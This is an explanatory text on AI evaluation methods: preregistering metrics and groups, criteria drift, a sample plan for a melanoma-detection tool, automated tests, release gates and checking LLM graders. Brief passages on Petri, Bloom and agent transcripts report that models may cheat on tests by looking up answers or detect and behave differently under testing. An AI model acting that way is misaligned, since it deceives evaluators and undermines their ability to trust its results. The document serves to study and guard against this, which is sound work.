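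An evaluator can also change the result by changing the list of groups, even if the metric stays the same. The gap in recall between Black and white people was 12.1 percentage points, which was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 23.8). The survey also recorded 133 other yes-or-no attributes, such as whether a person was widowed. An analyst who checks all 134 will find some gaps by chance, and a common correction is to require much stronger evidence for each one. With this correction, the interval for race widened to between −9.3 and 33.4 points, and the gap was no longer significant. The correction is good practice, but a company could misuse it to make a gap look insignificant by adding attributes that nobody had asked about, unless it has to name the groups in advance.

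Evaluators can also apply a single metric in different ways. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) built 61,440 models to predict which low-income people in the US had public health insurance. They scored each model by the larger of two gaps between racial groups, one in recall and one in false-positive rate. A score of 0 meant no gap, and 1 meant the largest possible gap.

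They then scored every model in 28 ways by combining three choices. They either compared all racial groups or put everyone outside the largest group together, kept or dropped some small groups, and used either all the test data or one of six subsets, such as people in Los Angeles. For 94.51% of the models, the highest and lowest scores were at least 0.9 apart. Two models they examined closely scored 0.638 and 1.000 under the original method, but both could reach a perfect 0 with a different scoring method and no change to the model.

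An honest evaluator would probably see less variation than this. Simson and colleagues strongly discourage dropping small groups, and included the option partly to show the harm it does. Some groups were also tiny, and a gap based on a handful of people can be very large by chance. But a careful team might make some of the choices either way, such as whether to merge groups. Simson and colleagues suggest calculating the score under every plausible combination of choices, which complements a plan by showing readers how much the planned choice matters.

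### What happened when researchers had to commit in advance

Teams increasingly use language models to grade text, and they can adjust the instructions until the grades suit them. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose fixing the instructions in advance and then running them on the next suitable model released by any of several companies, because teams cannot tune the instructions to a model that does not exist yet.

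They tried 11 configurations on 20 models, using two tasks where they knew the right answer. One was to find AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. The other was to judge which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, when the later day had fewer about half the time. A configuration produced a false result if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the later day at least 53% of the time. In the first task, 17 of the 23 false results on one model disappeared on the next, as did 32 of 44 in the second task. They also preregistered a run, in which 6 of 7 false results disappeared.

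Luck probably explains much of this. In the diary task, about a quarter of all valid combinations of model and configuration gave a false result. After a false result on one model, the next model also gave one about a quarter of the time. Even so, this is good evidence that a favourable result from a tuned grader means little until someone repeats it under fixed rules. The wait for a new model averaged about two weeks.

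Medicine has a longer record of fixing plans in advance. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at 55 large US trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later (8%). Researchers had declared the main outcome in a public register before publication for all of the later trials and none of the earlier ones. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment significantly improved some other heart-related measure, so researchers might have reported a success in almost half of them if they had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards.

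This comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from other changes around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin checked whether later trials had compared treatments with stronger alternatives, but the share using a placebo was similar (60% before and 64% after). They also consider that there may have been fewer effective new drugs to test.

Some psychology journals accept *registered reports*, where they review a study's plan and decide whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021) compared 71 of these with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Early planning may account for only part of the difference, because researchers may use the format for riskier ideas, and journals that decide in advance cannot reject disappointing results.

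*Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) found a much smaller difference with ordinary preregistration. It matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones that were not preregistered. The proportion of positive results was 0.69 with preregistration and 0.68 without. The preregistered studies more often justified their sample size with a calculation (55% against 23%) and typically had more participants (a median of 216 against 116). This gives some support to Cresswell's idea that early planning makes people think harder, although careful researchers may simply be more likely to preregister.

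The contrast suggests that a plan does more good when somebody enforces it. If only the skin tool's developers have a copy of their plan, they may depart from it without telling anyone. It would be safer to also give a copy to an auditor outside the development team and have the auditor decide whether the tool has passed.

### The case for choosing later

People often do not know what they want from a system until they see what it produces. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed nine people who used language models in their work. The participants set up automated checks for a model that picked out names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. They graded some of the outputs as good or bad, and a tool called EvalGen searched for checks that matched their grades.

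Grading changed the participants' criteria in two ways, which the researchers call *criteria drift*. Five participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. One participant noticed that the model sometimes copied a hashtag such as "#Nike" and sometimes wrote "Nike", and had to decide whether that mattered. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the participant said. Another gave an output a bad grade to be consistent with earlier grades, without believing that it was bad. Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely determine the criteria before people judge outputs.

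This is a serious objection to Cresswell's advice. A team knows least about its system at the start of a project. If it keeps its first criteria, it may carefully measure something its users turn out not to care about. Later work has taken the finding into account. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), by the designers of a scoring tool called Attune, criticises several earlier tools for making users state their criteria up front.

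But drift can also excuse the system's failures. Two participants in Shankar and colleagues' study first required every name in an output to be a proper noun. After seeing outputs that failed, they wanted to require this of only most names. They may have realised that the original rule was too strict, or they may have lowered the standard to what the model could do. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises a similar doubt about whether people's criteria really change or whether people are reacting to peculiarities of the outputs in front of them. Looking at the same outputs again cannot show which explanation is right.

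The objection also applies more to some goals than to others. A doctor might well change their view of what makes a good referral letter after reading 100 letters, but reading 100 of the tool's results would not change whether a mark was melanoma, because a laboratory report determines that.

No plan written before a general-purpose model's development could cover every later use of the model. The practices' letter-writing agent, for example, uses a language model that was trained for no particular task. A receptionist might start using the agent to translate letters for patients, which neither the model's developer nor the practices had planned. Good results on English letters would be little evidence that the translations were good, so the practices should choose metrics for translation before they allow it. NIST's *Measure*, a web page of suggestions for applying its risk framework, likewise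 recommends that organisations reassess their metrics regularly and develop new ones when the existing ones are insufficient.

Some researchers also worry that early plans discourage discovery, but the available evidence, again from registered reports, is reassuring. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers in psychology and neuroscience. They rated the registered reports as more rigorous and saw no difference in novelty or creativity.

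### A plan with room to learn

A team can keep most of the benefits of both approaches by setting two deadlines. It should write a rough plan before development, because early discussion exposes disagreements. To avoid choosing metrics that make the tool look good, it only has to fix them before it sees the results that will decide whether the tool passes. Between the two deadlines, it can revise the plan as it learns from its system. The procedure has four parts.

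**Exploration uses separate data.** The team sets aside some photographs or letters for exploration, grades the outputs, and revises its criteria as often as it likes. A participant in Shankar and colleagues' study suggested making everyone look at 20 outputs first. Results from this phase cannot count towards a pass. In *Aegix Pulse* (2026), the developers of an AI writing system followed this rule by treating all their pilot cases as diagnostic, and they kept the failed attempts on record. They also ruled out presenting the formal test data as independent evidence again after using them to tune a later version.

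A team should freeze and date its plan, which fixes the metrics, pass marks, groups, data and rules for excluding cases. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) recorded the minute its plan was frozen and a digital fingerprint of the file, a code that would no longer match if anyone edited it. A small team could instead email the plan to its auditor. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations, records whether a publicly verifiable plan of this kind existed before the evaluation.

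The plan should also cover what happens when a test does not work. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) listed every prediction as passed, failed or impossible to score, and never reclassified an unscorable prediction as a pass or a fail. A near miss should count as a failure. One check in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) required a score of 0.999, and the researchers reported their 0.9978 as a fail.

NIST recommends documenting "considered but unused metrics", as well as any risks the organisation will not measure and why. An auditor can use this record to see whether the team dropped a metric before or after it gave an unwelcome result.

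The team should keep a similar list of rejected versions, but the auditor should read it with care. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) reports that a reasonable search for fairer models can pass over the one that later proves fairest on new data. The researchers therefore doubt that regulators should punish firms for rejecting such a model. Such penalties would give firms a reason to stop keeping records.

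A log should record every amendment's date, the old and new wording, the reason, and who has seen results that the change could affect. If nobody has seen such results, the new wording replaces the old. *From Plato to Aristotle* followed this approach, amending one plan before opening the data that plan covered.

If someone has already seen the results when the plan changes, the team should report them under both versions of the plan, and the tool should pass under the new version only if it succeeds on new data. Van den Akker and colleagues realised late that their planned comparison was unfair because it included hypotheses predicting no effect. They excluded these hypotheses, disclosed the change, and reported both the original and revised analyses, which gave almost identical results.

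### A one-page plan for the skin tool

All the numerical pass marks in this plan require 95% confidence.

| Item | Version 1.0, 1 March |
|---|---|
| Use | Helps family doctors decide whether to refer adults. Patients do not use it alone |
| Exploration data | 300 archived melanomas and 3,000 harmless marks |
| Final test data | 601 melanomas from other hospitals and 6,000 harmless marks from family practices, with one photograph per patient. An outside auditor keeps them |
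| Melanomas found | Recall of at least 95%: no more than 21 misses |
| False alarms | Specificity of at least 80.8%, so that specialists can see everyone referred |
| Dark skin | Recall of at least 90%: no more than 2 misses among the 61 melanomas on dark skin. The team also reports the gap from light skin |
| Poor photographs | Recall of at least 90% on blurred and dim copies |
| Privacy | An attack that wrongly picks out 1% of outsiders picks out no more than 3% of training patients |
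| Soft goals | The doctor stays in control, and patients can question a referral. A panel of doctors and patients judges the evidence |
| Not measured | Highlighted areas and warnings of uncertainty, because the first release will show neither |
| Exclusions | Only photographs with no laboratory report or follow-up record |
| Versions | One version takes the final test. If it fails, the next needs new photographs |
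| Rejected metrics | Accuracy (99% is possible without finding any melanoma); F1 (hides the weight given to missed cancers); the recall gap alone (worse results on light skin would shrink it) |
| **Amendment 1, 20 April** | **Old:** no separate check by part of the body. **New:** recall of at least 90% on palms, on soles and under nails, with no more than 1 miss among the 46 such melanomas in the final test. **Reason:** during exploration, a dermatologist noticed that the tool had missed 5 of 14. **Results seen:** none from the final test. **Approved by:** the auditor and the panel |

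The pass mark is 90% for dark skin, lower than the 95% overall, because the hospitals could supply only 61 melanomas on dark skin. The team should get the agreement of patients with dark skin to this lower mark, and state the 90% figure wherever it advertises the 95%.

The amendment is an example of criteria drift, because the dermatologist thought of the new criterion only after seeing the tool's mistakes. The added check makes the tool harder to approve, since a version that finds 97% of melanomas on these parts of the body would pass it only about 60% of the time. Even an amended plan covers only the harms someone has thought of, and developers may start training the tool to score well on the plan's metrics.

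Suppose the tool then misses 24 of the 601 melanomas. Its recall is 96%, but the plan allows only 21 misses, so it fails. A developer points out that four of the missed melanomas were in blurred photographs and proposes leaving those out, which would leave 20 misses among 597, enough to pass. The auditor should refuse this as a way to pass the current test, even though the proposal sounds reasonable and the team might have agreed in March to have the tool reject blurred pictures and ask for new ones. The developers can still add that feature, amend the plan and test the new version on new photographs.

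## Building the automated tests

The auditor runs the final test in the skin tool's plan once per version. Before each final test, the developers may change the tool hundreds of times, and any change could harm something the plan protects. If automated tests run after every change, the developers can find the damage while it is still easy to undo.

### From a pass mark to a test

A developer who wants to change the tool submits the new code or newly trained model to a server, which then follows a fixed routine:

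1. It loads that exact version of the tool and a fixed, numbered version of the test photographs.
2. It runs the tool on every photograph and saves each result.
3. It calculates the metric.
4. It compares the metric with the pass mark, or with the result of the last approved version.
5. It accepts the change, issues a warning or blocks the change.

The developers need the saved results to see which melanomas the tool missed, and they need a record of exactly what ran. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice*, a guide that recommends recording the model and code versions and all the settings. It also recommends numbering each version of the test, so that developers can check whether a rise in recall might have come from easier photographs.

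If the tool takes a tenth of a second per photograph, the server can check 3,360 photographs in under six minutes, which is fast enough to run on every change. Slower tests can run nightly or weekly. The 601 melanomas reserved for the final test should stay off this server, because repeated testing on them would favour versions that score well by luck.

### Scoring on held-out data

The simplest automated test scores the tool on labelled cases that the developers did not use for training. The team first has to obtain laboratory reports or pay experts for the labels, but after that each run costs almost nothing.

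Such a test can give inflated scores if the system has already seen the answers. Language models are especially prone to this because they learn from much of the public web, so the network suggests keeping questions or answers private. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a voluntary NIST programme that scores models on hidden test data.

Wrong labels also distort results, and they affect some metrics more than others. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes grading errors in τ-bench, a set of customer service tasks for AI agents. An agent that was confident and right looked overconfident when the answer key was wrong. After the researchers removed tasks with known errors, almost every agent scored better at predicting its own failures.

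Test data can also go out of date. A set of photographs from 2024 contains none from a camera released in 2026.

### Changing the input

*Metamorphic testing*, a software engineering technique, changes an input and checks whether the output changes as it should. It is useful because knowing how an answer should change is often easier than knowing the right answer. *Opening the Software Engineering Toolbox for the Assessment of Trustworthy AI* (Ahuja, Belaid and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a system that ranks job applicants. Adding relevant keywords to a CV should improve its ranking, even though nobody knows exactly where it belongs.

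Ribeiro, Wu, Guestrin and Singh popularised such tests for language systems in 2020 with a method and software tool called CheckList. It has three types of test:

- *Minimum functionality tests* use simple cases with known answers.
- *Invariance tests* make a change that should not affect the answer, such as replacing one city's name with another in a review.
- *Directional tests* make a change that should move the answer a certain way, or at least not the opposite way. Adding an insult to a message should not make a system rate it as more positive.

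In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

For the skin tool, an invariance test could rotate each photograph by 90 degrees, and a directional test could check that blurring a picture does not make the tool more certain. For the letter-writing agent, the team could change only the patient's name to one more common in another ethnic group, then check that the letter is just as urgent. The *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other civil society groups, asks NIST to recommend this kind of check for high-stakes systems.

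Invariance tests can use unlabelled cases, which saves the work of labelling. But they cannot replace scoring on labelled data, because a tool that refers every patient would pass them all. The change made to the input may also be a poor imitation of the real difference. For example, digitally darkening a photograph of light skin does not show how melanoma looks on dark skin.

The idea has since spread to agents. The Princeton University researchers tested 14 leading models by rewording instructions, reordering data and simulating faults such as a service that fails to respond. The agents often coped with the faults but failed when the same request was worded differently.

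A team also has to choose which combinations of conditions to test. Six skin types, five cameras, four kinds of lighting and three age bands make 360 combinations, but 30 well-chosen photographs can include every pair of conditions. Ahuja and colleagues report that testing all pairs has found over 95% of faults in a wide range of software. The figure may not apply to the skin tool, which can work on one photograph and fail on another with the same combination of conditions. The method is better for finding gaps in the test data than for measuring recall.

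### Searching for failures

People can write tests only for problems they have thought of. An automated search can find others by generating many inputs and keeping those that make the system fail, but the team has to supply a rule for recognising a failure. Ahuja and colleagues describe one option, which is to compare several systems built for the same task and look for inputs on which they disagree. This doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but it cannot reveal mistakes that all the systems share.

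For the skin tool, a program could make 1,000 slight changes of brightness, blur and cropping to each of 360 archived photos of melanomas, looking for any that turn "refer" into "do not refer". At a tenth of a second per altered photo, this would take ten hours, so the team might run it once a week.

If the search finds nothing, the tool may still have faults outside the range searched. If it finds 40 failures, the team cannot tell how many patients those failures would affect, because the program searched for unusual pictures. The developers should add each realistic failure to the fixed tests, so that the tests catch it if a later change brings it back.

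### Simulated conversations and tasks

Agents and chatbots need tests that last for several steps. One approach is to have a language model play the user, let the system under test respond, and have another model grade the transcript. Anthropic has released two open-source tools for this, Petri and Bloom.

Petri tests a model in many conversations with simulated users and tools, and can reveal problems that nobody had specified. Anthropic built it because there were too many possible behaviours for people to test by hand. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and made the tests more realistic, so that models would be less likely to detect that they were being tested.

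Bloom measures one behaviour that the researcher chooses. It generates scenarios automatically and estimates how often and how severely the behaviour occurs (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025, *Bloom*). Meridian Labs' current documentation, *Petri Bloom*, shows how to edit the output of intermediate stages. The practices could use Petri to look for unexpected behaviour in the letter agent, and Bloom to measure how often the agent sends a letter without the doctor's approval. A pass mark is easier to set for Bloom's result because the result is a rate for a defined behaviour. To compare two versions of the agent, the team should run both on the same scenarios.

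These tests cost more than scoring photographs. If each simulated task costs 50 cents, running 200 scenarios five times each costs $500 per version.

Simulated users can also behave differently from real ones. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes a study that compared simulated shoppers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the shopper. The simulated shoppers were more polite and asked more questions than real people. The agents did worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulations predicted results for these speakers less accurately.

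A model may cheat on a test by finding the answers online, or behave differently because it has detected the test. The network recommends reporting any sign that a model has detected a test, but warns that a model may do so without mentioning it. NIST's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* recommends using AI tools to help people search transcripts for cheating and other problems.

### Checking a model used as a grader

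A team should check its grading model against people before relying on it. Suppose that two doctors independently label 200 of the agent's letters and settle their disagreements. They find 180 acceptable and 20 unacceptable. The grading model then labels the same letters:

| | Grader: unacceptable | Grader: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors: unacceptable | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Doctors: acceptable | 6 | 174 | 180 |
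| Total | 14 | 186 | 200 |

The grader agrees with the doctors on 182 letters, or 91%. This sounds good, but a grader that called every letter acceptable would agree on 90%. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the grader and the doctors labelled letters at random, but at the same rates as before, both would label 0.7% of letters "unacceptable" (10% × 7%) and 83.7% "acceptable" (90% × 93%). Chance agreement is therefore 84.4%, and kappa is (0.91 − 0.844) / (1 − 0.844), or about 0.42. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

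Caban recommends this measure only when the same two raters sort every item into unordered categories. For three or more raters, he recommends Fleiss' kappa if every item has the same number of ratings, and Krippendorff's alpha if some ratings are missing or the scores are ordered, such as 1 to 5. He proposes a minimum of 0.70 for scoring safety or fairness and 0.80 for scoring that decides whether a system can be deployed. These cut-offs are judgement calls, but the letter grader falls well below both.

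The team should also look at the kinds of mistakes the grader makes. It misses 12 of the 20 unacceptable letters, so an agent could get much worse without the test showing it.

The doctors' labels may be unreliable too. Chehbouni and colleagues cite research showing that a grader's correlation with human labels can look artificially high when the labelers are uncertain. The team should therefore measure the doctors' agreement before they resolve any disagreements.

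Grading models also have known biases. Zheng and colleagues showed in 2023 that they can favour longer answers and be swayed by the order in which two answers appear. A team can check for both biases by padding some letters with empty sentences and swapping the order of others. Chehbouni and colleagues add that graders often apply their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in their instructions. According to RAND, a US research organisation, existing methods of grading with language models can produce results that differ from expert judgement, particularly in specialised scientific and safety-critical fields. If a simple program can do the check, such as confirming that the letter contains the right date of birth, the team should use the program instead of a grading model.

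A company may also withdraw the grading model, a risk NFHA faced when it tested whether language models steered homebuyers by race. If the practices keep the 200 labelled letters, they can quickly check a replacement against them. NFHA also found that people had to read the raw data to catch invented content and faulty prompts that automated scoring had missed.

Errors can build up when a test has several automated stages. In Caban's example, a test loses 30% of its validity when a model writes the tasks, 20% when a model plays the user and 25% when a model grades the result, which leaves at most 42% (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75). He presents this as a rough model that assumes the stages' errors are independent, and he could not estimate the grading stage for any of the benchmarks he examined, so the 42% is only an illustration. The problem is still real, because two graders may agree perfectly about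 a conversation that no patient would have. The team should check each stage, and should also check some complete cases with real doctors and patients.

Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents, and 26 of them did not report a basic check, a measure of agreement corrected for chance. He chose the papers to cover particular problems, so the share may differ across the whole field.

### What the official guidance covers

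In January 2026, NIST released a draft of AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, which gives voluntary guidance mainly for technical staff. It covers three stages: defining the objective and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), the draft calls for evaluators to state whether a benchmark measures their goal directly or is only a proxy, give margins of error, avoid claiming more than the test supports, and think carefully before giving a model internet access. The draft treats automated benchmarks as most suitable for structured tasks with verifiable answers, and less suitable for subjective tasks or those involving people.

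The network's guide for outside evaluators builds on the draft. It recommends starting with small trial runs, reading transcripts of failures, and checking automated graders against human judgements on a representative sample. It also suggests splitting the test items into three separate sets: two to five items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final result.

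The guide describes these shares as a rule of thumb, and they would be a poor choice for the skin tool. The team's plan has 901 melanomas, and 20% of them is about 180. With so few, a tool that really finds 97% of melanomas would probably fail the final test.

Both documents focus on what language models can do, which is only a small part of trustworthiness. The network's guide doesn't cover building new tests, interpreting results, attacks on safeguards, or measuring how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, as Petri and Bloom do. It refers readers elsewhere for detailed advice on agents. The Princeton University researchers want NIST to add repeated runs, altered inputs and the severity of failures. NFHA asks for tests of discrimination, results for each protected group, and advice on what to do when a test reveals harm.

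Other NIST work fills some of these gaps. NIST (2026) designed the TEVV-Athlon framework for many kinds of AI, including statistical machine-learning models such as the skin tool. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft open for comments until 22 February 2027, covers uplift (how much AI improves people's ability to carry out tasks), which the network's guide leaves out. A team still has to decide which failures should stop a release.

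### The release gate

A *release gate* is the set of rules that decides whether a change can go ahead. A failed test should block the change if the failure could mean serious harm and the team has good reason to trust the result. Otherwise it should produce a warning that somebody has to read. The practices might use these rules:

| Test | If it fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No photograph leaves the practice's computers | Block | This is an exact constraint |
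| The tool finds as many melanomas as the last approved version, overall and on dark skin | Block | Missed cancers do serious harm, and laboratory reports give the right answers |
| The letter agent opens only the right patient's record | Block | The logs show any violation clearly |
| Rotating a photograph does not change the result | Warn | A few changes in borderline cases may do little harm |
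| The grading model finds the letters acceptable | Warn, and have a doctor read a sample | The grader misses most unacceptable letters |
| Any test in its first month | Warn | The team does not yet know how often it raises false alarms |

A false alarm occurs when a test fails a new version that is no worse than the old one. This can happen because two versions that are equally good overall will miss different melanomas, and the test photographs may happen to include more of the ones the new version misses.

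A *sign test* is one way to allow for this noise. The team runs both versions on the same melanomas and ignores those that both find or both miss. If the versions are equally good, each remaining melanoma is equally likely to be a loss (only the old version found it) or a gain (only the new version did). Five losses and no gains would then have a probability of (1/2)^5, or about 3%. A team that accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm would block the change.

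The test should compare each new version with the last approved version, not the one just before it. Otherwise, ten successive changes could each add one missed melanoma without triggering an alarm.

The risk of a false alarm grows with the number of tests. If 20 independent tests each have a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If most harmless changes set off a false alarm, developers will soon stop taking alarms seriously.

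The *Bonferroni correction* divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests. To keep the overall risk at 5% or less, each of the 20 tests can have a false-alarm rate of at most 0.25%. This works even if the tests share photographs, but it makes real harm harder to detect. With no gains, the sign test now needs nine losses instead of five, since (1/2)^8 is 0.39% and (1/2)^9 is 0.20%.

Suppose the approved version finds 56 of 60 melanomas on dark skin. A change then gives each of those 56 a 15% chance of being missed, and the changed version still misses the other 4. The uncorrected test would detect this decline 94% of the time, but the corrected test would detect it only 47% of the time. To raise the corrected test's detection rate to 94%, the team would need about 96 melanomas on dark skin instead of 60.

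The team can instead divide the 5% unequally. If it gives the dark-skin test 2%, six losses are enough, and the chance of detecting the harm rises to 86%. The other 19 tests share the remaining 3%, so each of them would need ten losses instead of nine. This seems worthwhile if the group that ranked the goals put equal performance near the top. The team should fix the shares in its plan before it sees any results.

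When new cases are easy to generate, as with simulated tasks for the letter agent, the team can repeat a failed test on new cases and block the change only if it fails again. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, both will raise false alarms only 0.25% of the time. Repeating the skin tool's test on the same photographs would not help, because the same model would give the same results.

### Privacy training and dark skin

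The attack described earlier picks out 6% of the skin tool's training patients. The plan allows only 3%, so the developers retrain the tool with differential privacy. The server then compares the two versions on archived cases:

| | Ordinary training | Privacy training |
|---|---|---|
| Training patients picked out by the attack | 6.0% | 1.4% |
| Specificity on 3,000 harmless marks | 82.5% | 82.3% |
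| Melanomas found on light skin | 286 of 300 (95.3%) | 285 of 300 (95.0%) |
| Melanomas found on dark skin | 56 of 60 (93.3%) | 47 of 60 (78.3%) |
| Overall recall for the practices' patients | 95.3% | 94.7% |

The last row assumes that 2% of the practices' melanomas are on dark skin, so overall recall falls by only 0.6 percentage points.

The separate results show the harm. On light skin, the new version loses eight melanomas and gains seven, which could easily be chance. On dark skin, it loses nine and gains none. Two equally good versions would produce such a one-sided result only 0.20% of the time, so the gate blocks the change even if the 5% is divided equally among 20 tests, which gives each a threshold of 0.25%. With one gain and ten losses, recall would still have been 78.3%, but the probability would have been 0.59% and the gate would have let the change through. This is another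 reason to give the dark-skin test a larger share of the 5%.

The likely cause is that privacy training limits how much any single photograph can influence the model. To check this, the developers should train several versions with privacy training and several without, using the same data and different random starting points. If recall on dark skin is consistently lower with privacy training, chance is an unlikely explanation.

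They could then add photographs of dark skin to the training data, or weaken the privacy protection slightly, since 1.4% is well below the limit of 3%. Either change could affect other goals, so the server should run every test again.

### Planting known faults

If a test never fails, the tool may be good or the test may be broken. To find out which, the team can plant faults and count how many the tests detect. Software engineers call a similar practice *mutation testing*.

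The easiest way to check a test is to run a useless system through it. A program that always answers "do not refer" should fail the recall test, and one that always answers "refer" should fail on specificity. But useless systems sometimes pass. Caban cites a study in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks in one benchmark.

The team should also plant subtler faults. It could make 100 altered copies of the approved version's results, in each copy turning every melanoma found on dark skin into a miss with a probability of 15%. The gate should block about 47 of these copies if the 20 tests share the 5% equally, or about 86 if the dark-skin test gets 2%. If it blocks none, the server may be reading the wrong skin-tone labels.

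The other tests need to be checked with different planted faults. To check the privacy attack, the developers could train a version of the tool on many copies of the same few patients' photographs, so that it memorises them. If the attack cannot pick out those patients, its failure against the real tool is little evidence that the tool protects privacy. To check the letter grader, a doctor could insert wrong doses or another patient's name into good letters. Gupta and colleagues checked Bloom in a similar way, and it reliably distinguished ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave.

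To measure false alarms, the team can submit versions that should be no worse than the approved tool. For example, it could retrain the tool 20 times from different random starting points and count how many of the resulting versions the gate blocks. With an overall false-alarm risk of 5%, about one block would be normal. Five would suggest that the tests are too sensitive or that training is less stable than the team thought.

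Planted faults tend to be cruder than real ones, and they cannot reveal harms that nobody has written a test for. Missing a planted fault is therefore strong evidence that a test is weak, but catching one is only modest evidence that it is good. The team should repeat these checks whenever it changes the test data, the grading model or the gate's rules.

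## Which selection biases automated tests reduce, and which remain

Automated tests that always run cover more than checks a team picks by hand where it expects trouble, but people still decide which tests to write. A set of tests that catches every planted fault can therefore still miss a kind of harm that nobody thought to plant, which is a problem for Cresswell's claim that automated testing "removes selection bias".

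### A simple model of missed harms

Suppose changes to the skin tool cause 100 separate harms over several years. Half occur where the developers suspect trouble, such as when they expect privacy training to lower overall recall. A quarter occur where a test exists but nobody suspects a problem, such as recall on dark skin. The last quarter occur where there is no test, such as when the tool starts missing melanomas on tattooed skin and nobody has collected photographs of tattoos. Each check catches 80% of the harms in its own area.

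| Where the harm occurs | Harms | Found by hand-picked checks | Found by the full set of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected, and a test exists | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Not suspected, but a test exists | 25 | 0 | 20 |
| No test exists | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 60 |

Automation reduces the selection bias by raising the number of harms found from 40 to 60, but some bias remains because it does not help find the last 25.

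Hand-picked checks can also make developers overconfident. Developers who use them find harms only where they already suspected them, so they may conclude that they are good at predicting harm, although they foresaw only half of it. When they run the full set of tests, a third of the harms they find are ones they did not expect.

Automation loses its advantage if the tests miss too many harms. In the earlier example, correcting for 20 tests cut the chance of detecting a decline on dark skin from 94% to 47%. If each automated test caught only 47% of the harms in its area, the full set would find 35 harms, fewer than the hand-picked checks. The full set finds more than those checks only if each test catches at least 53%.

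Once the tests are running, adding new ones may be better than improving the old ones. Raising the catch rate from 80% to 90% would find seven or eight more harms, while covering half of the untested area would find ten more. Even perfect tests would find only 75 harms if nobody extended them to the untested area.

The model also assumes that every harm the developers suspect has an automated test. If 10 of the 50 suspected harms had no test, the full set would find only 52 harms. Checking those 10 by hand would bring the expected total back to 60, so developers should keep investigating the harms they suspect.

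### Checklists and open questions in drug trials

The proportions in the model are invented, but medical researchers have measured something similar. Staff in a drug trial can ask participants an open question, such as how they have been feeling, or go through a checklist of symptoms. With an open question, participants decide what to mention, much as developers who pick their own checks decide what to check.

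Cochrane's *Questioning clinical trial participants about their health*, a 2018 review, covers 33 studies that mostly compared open questions with checklists. In general, participants reported more symptoms when the questions were more specific. Where the reviewers could calculate a ratio, for every 100 participants who reported a problem on a checklist, 12 to 64 reported one in answer to an open question.

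Some of the extra reports may have nothing to do with the drug. *Rapid overview of systematic reviews of nocebo effects* summarises research on people who took placebos, whose symptoms no drug could have caused. In one review it covers, the odds of reporting a symptom were 2.6 times as high with structured questions. Another review compared 24 types of symptom and found no significant difference for 21 of them. Researchers deal with this in trials by asking the same questions of people who take the drug and people who do not. Running the old and new versions of the skin tool on the same photographs has a similar purpose.

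Checklists also miss information. Six studies in Cochrane's review suggested that an open question brought out the more severe or bothersome symptoms, and that a checklist then added some milder ones. In two others, some quite severe symptoms emerged only in interviews. *How experiences become data*, a study of two trials of malaria and HIV drugs, also found information in interviews that checklists had missed. This did not change which problems the staff attributed to the drugs, but the researchers concluded that no checklist could feasibly cover everything.

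Cochrane's reviewers could not tell whether the type of question affects a trial's ability to show that a drug is harmful, because the studies varied widely and many had weak methods. They suggest that checklists and open-ended questions may work best together. For AI, this supports running a fixed set of tests and also having people look for problems without a list.

### Which harms and groups have tests

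A team can automate only tests that already exist, and some harms get much more attention than others. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing general-purpose models, and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. They scored the reporting on each of seven topics from 0 (nothing reported) to 3 (enough detail to understand and interpret the evaluation). They also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models.

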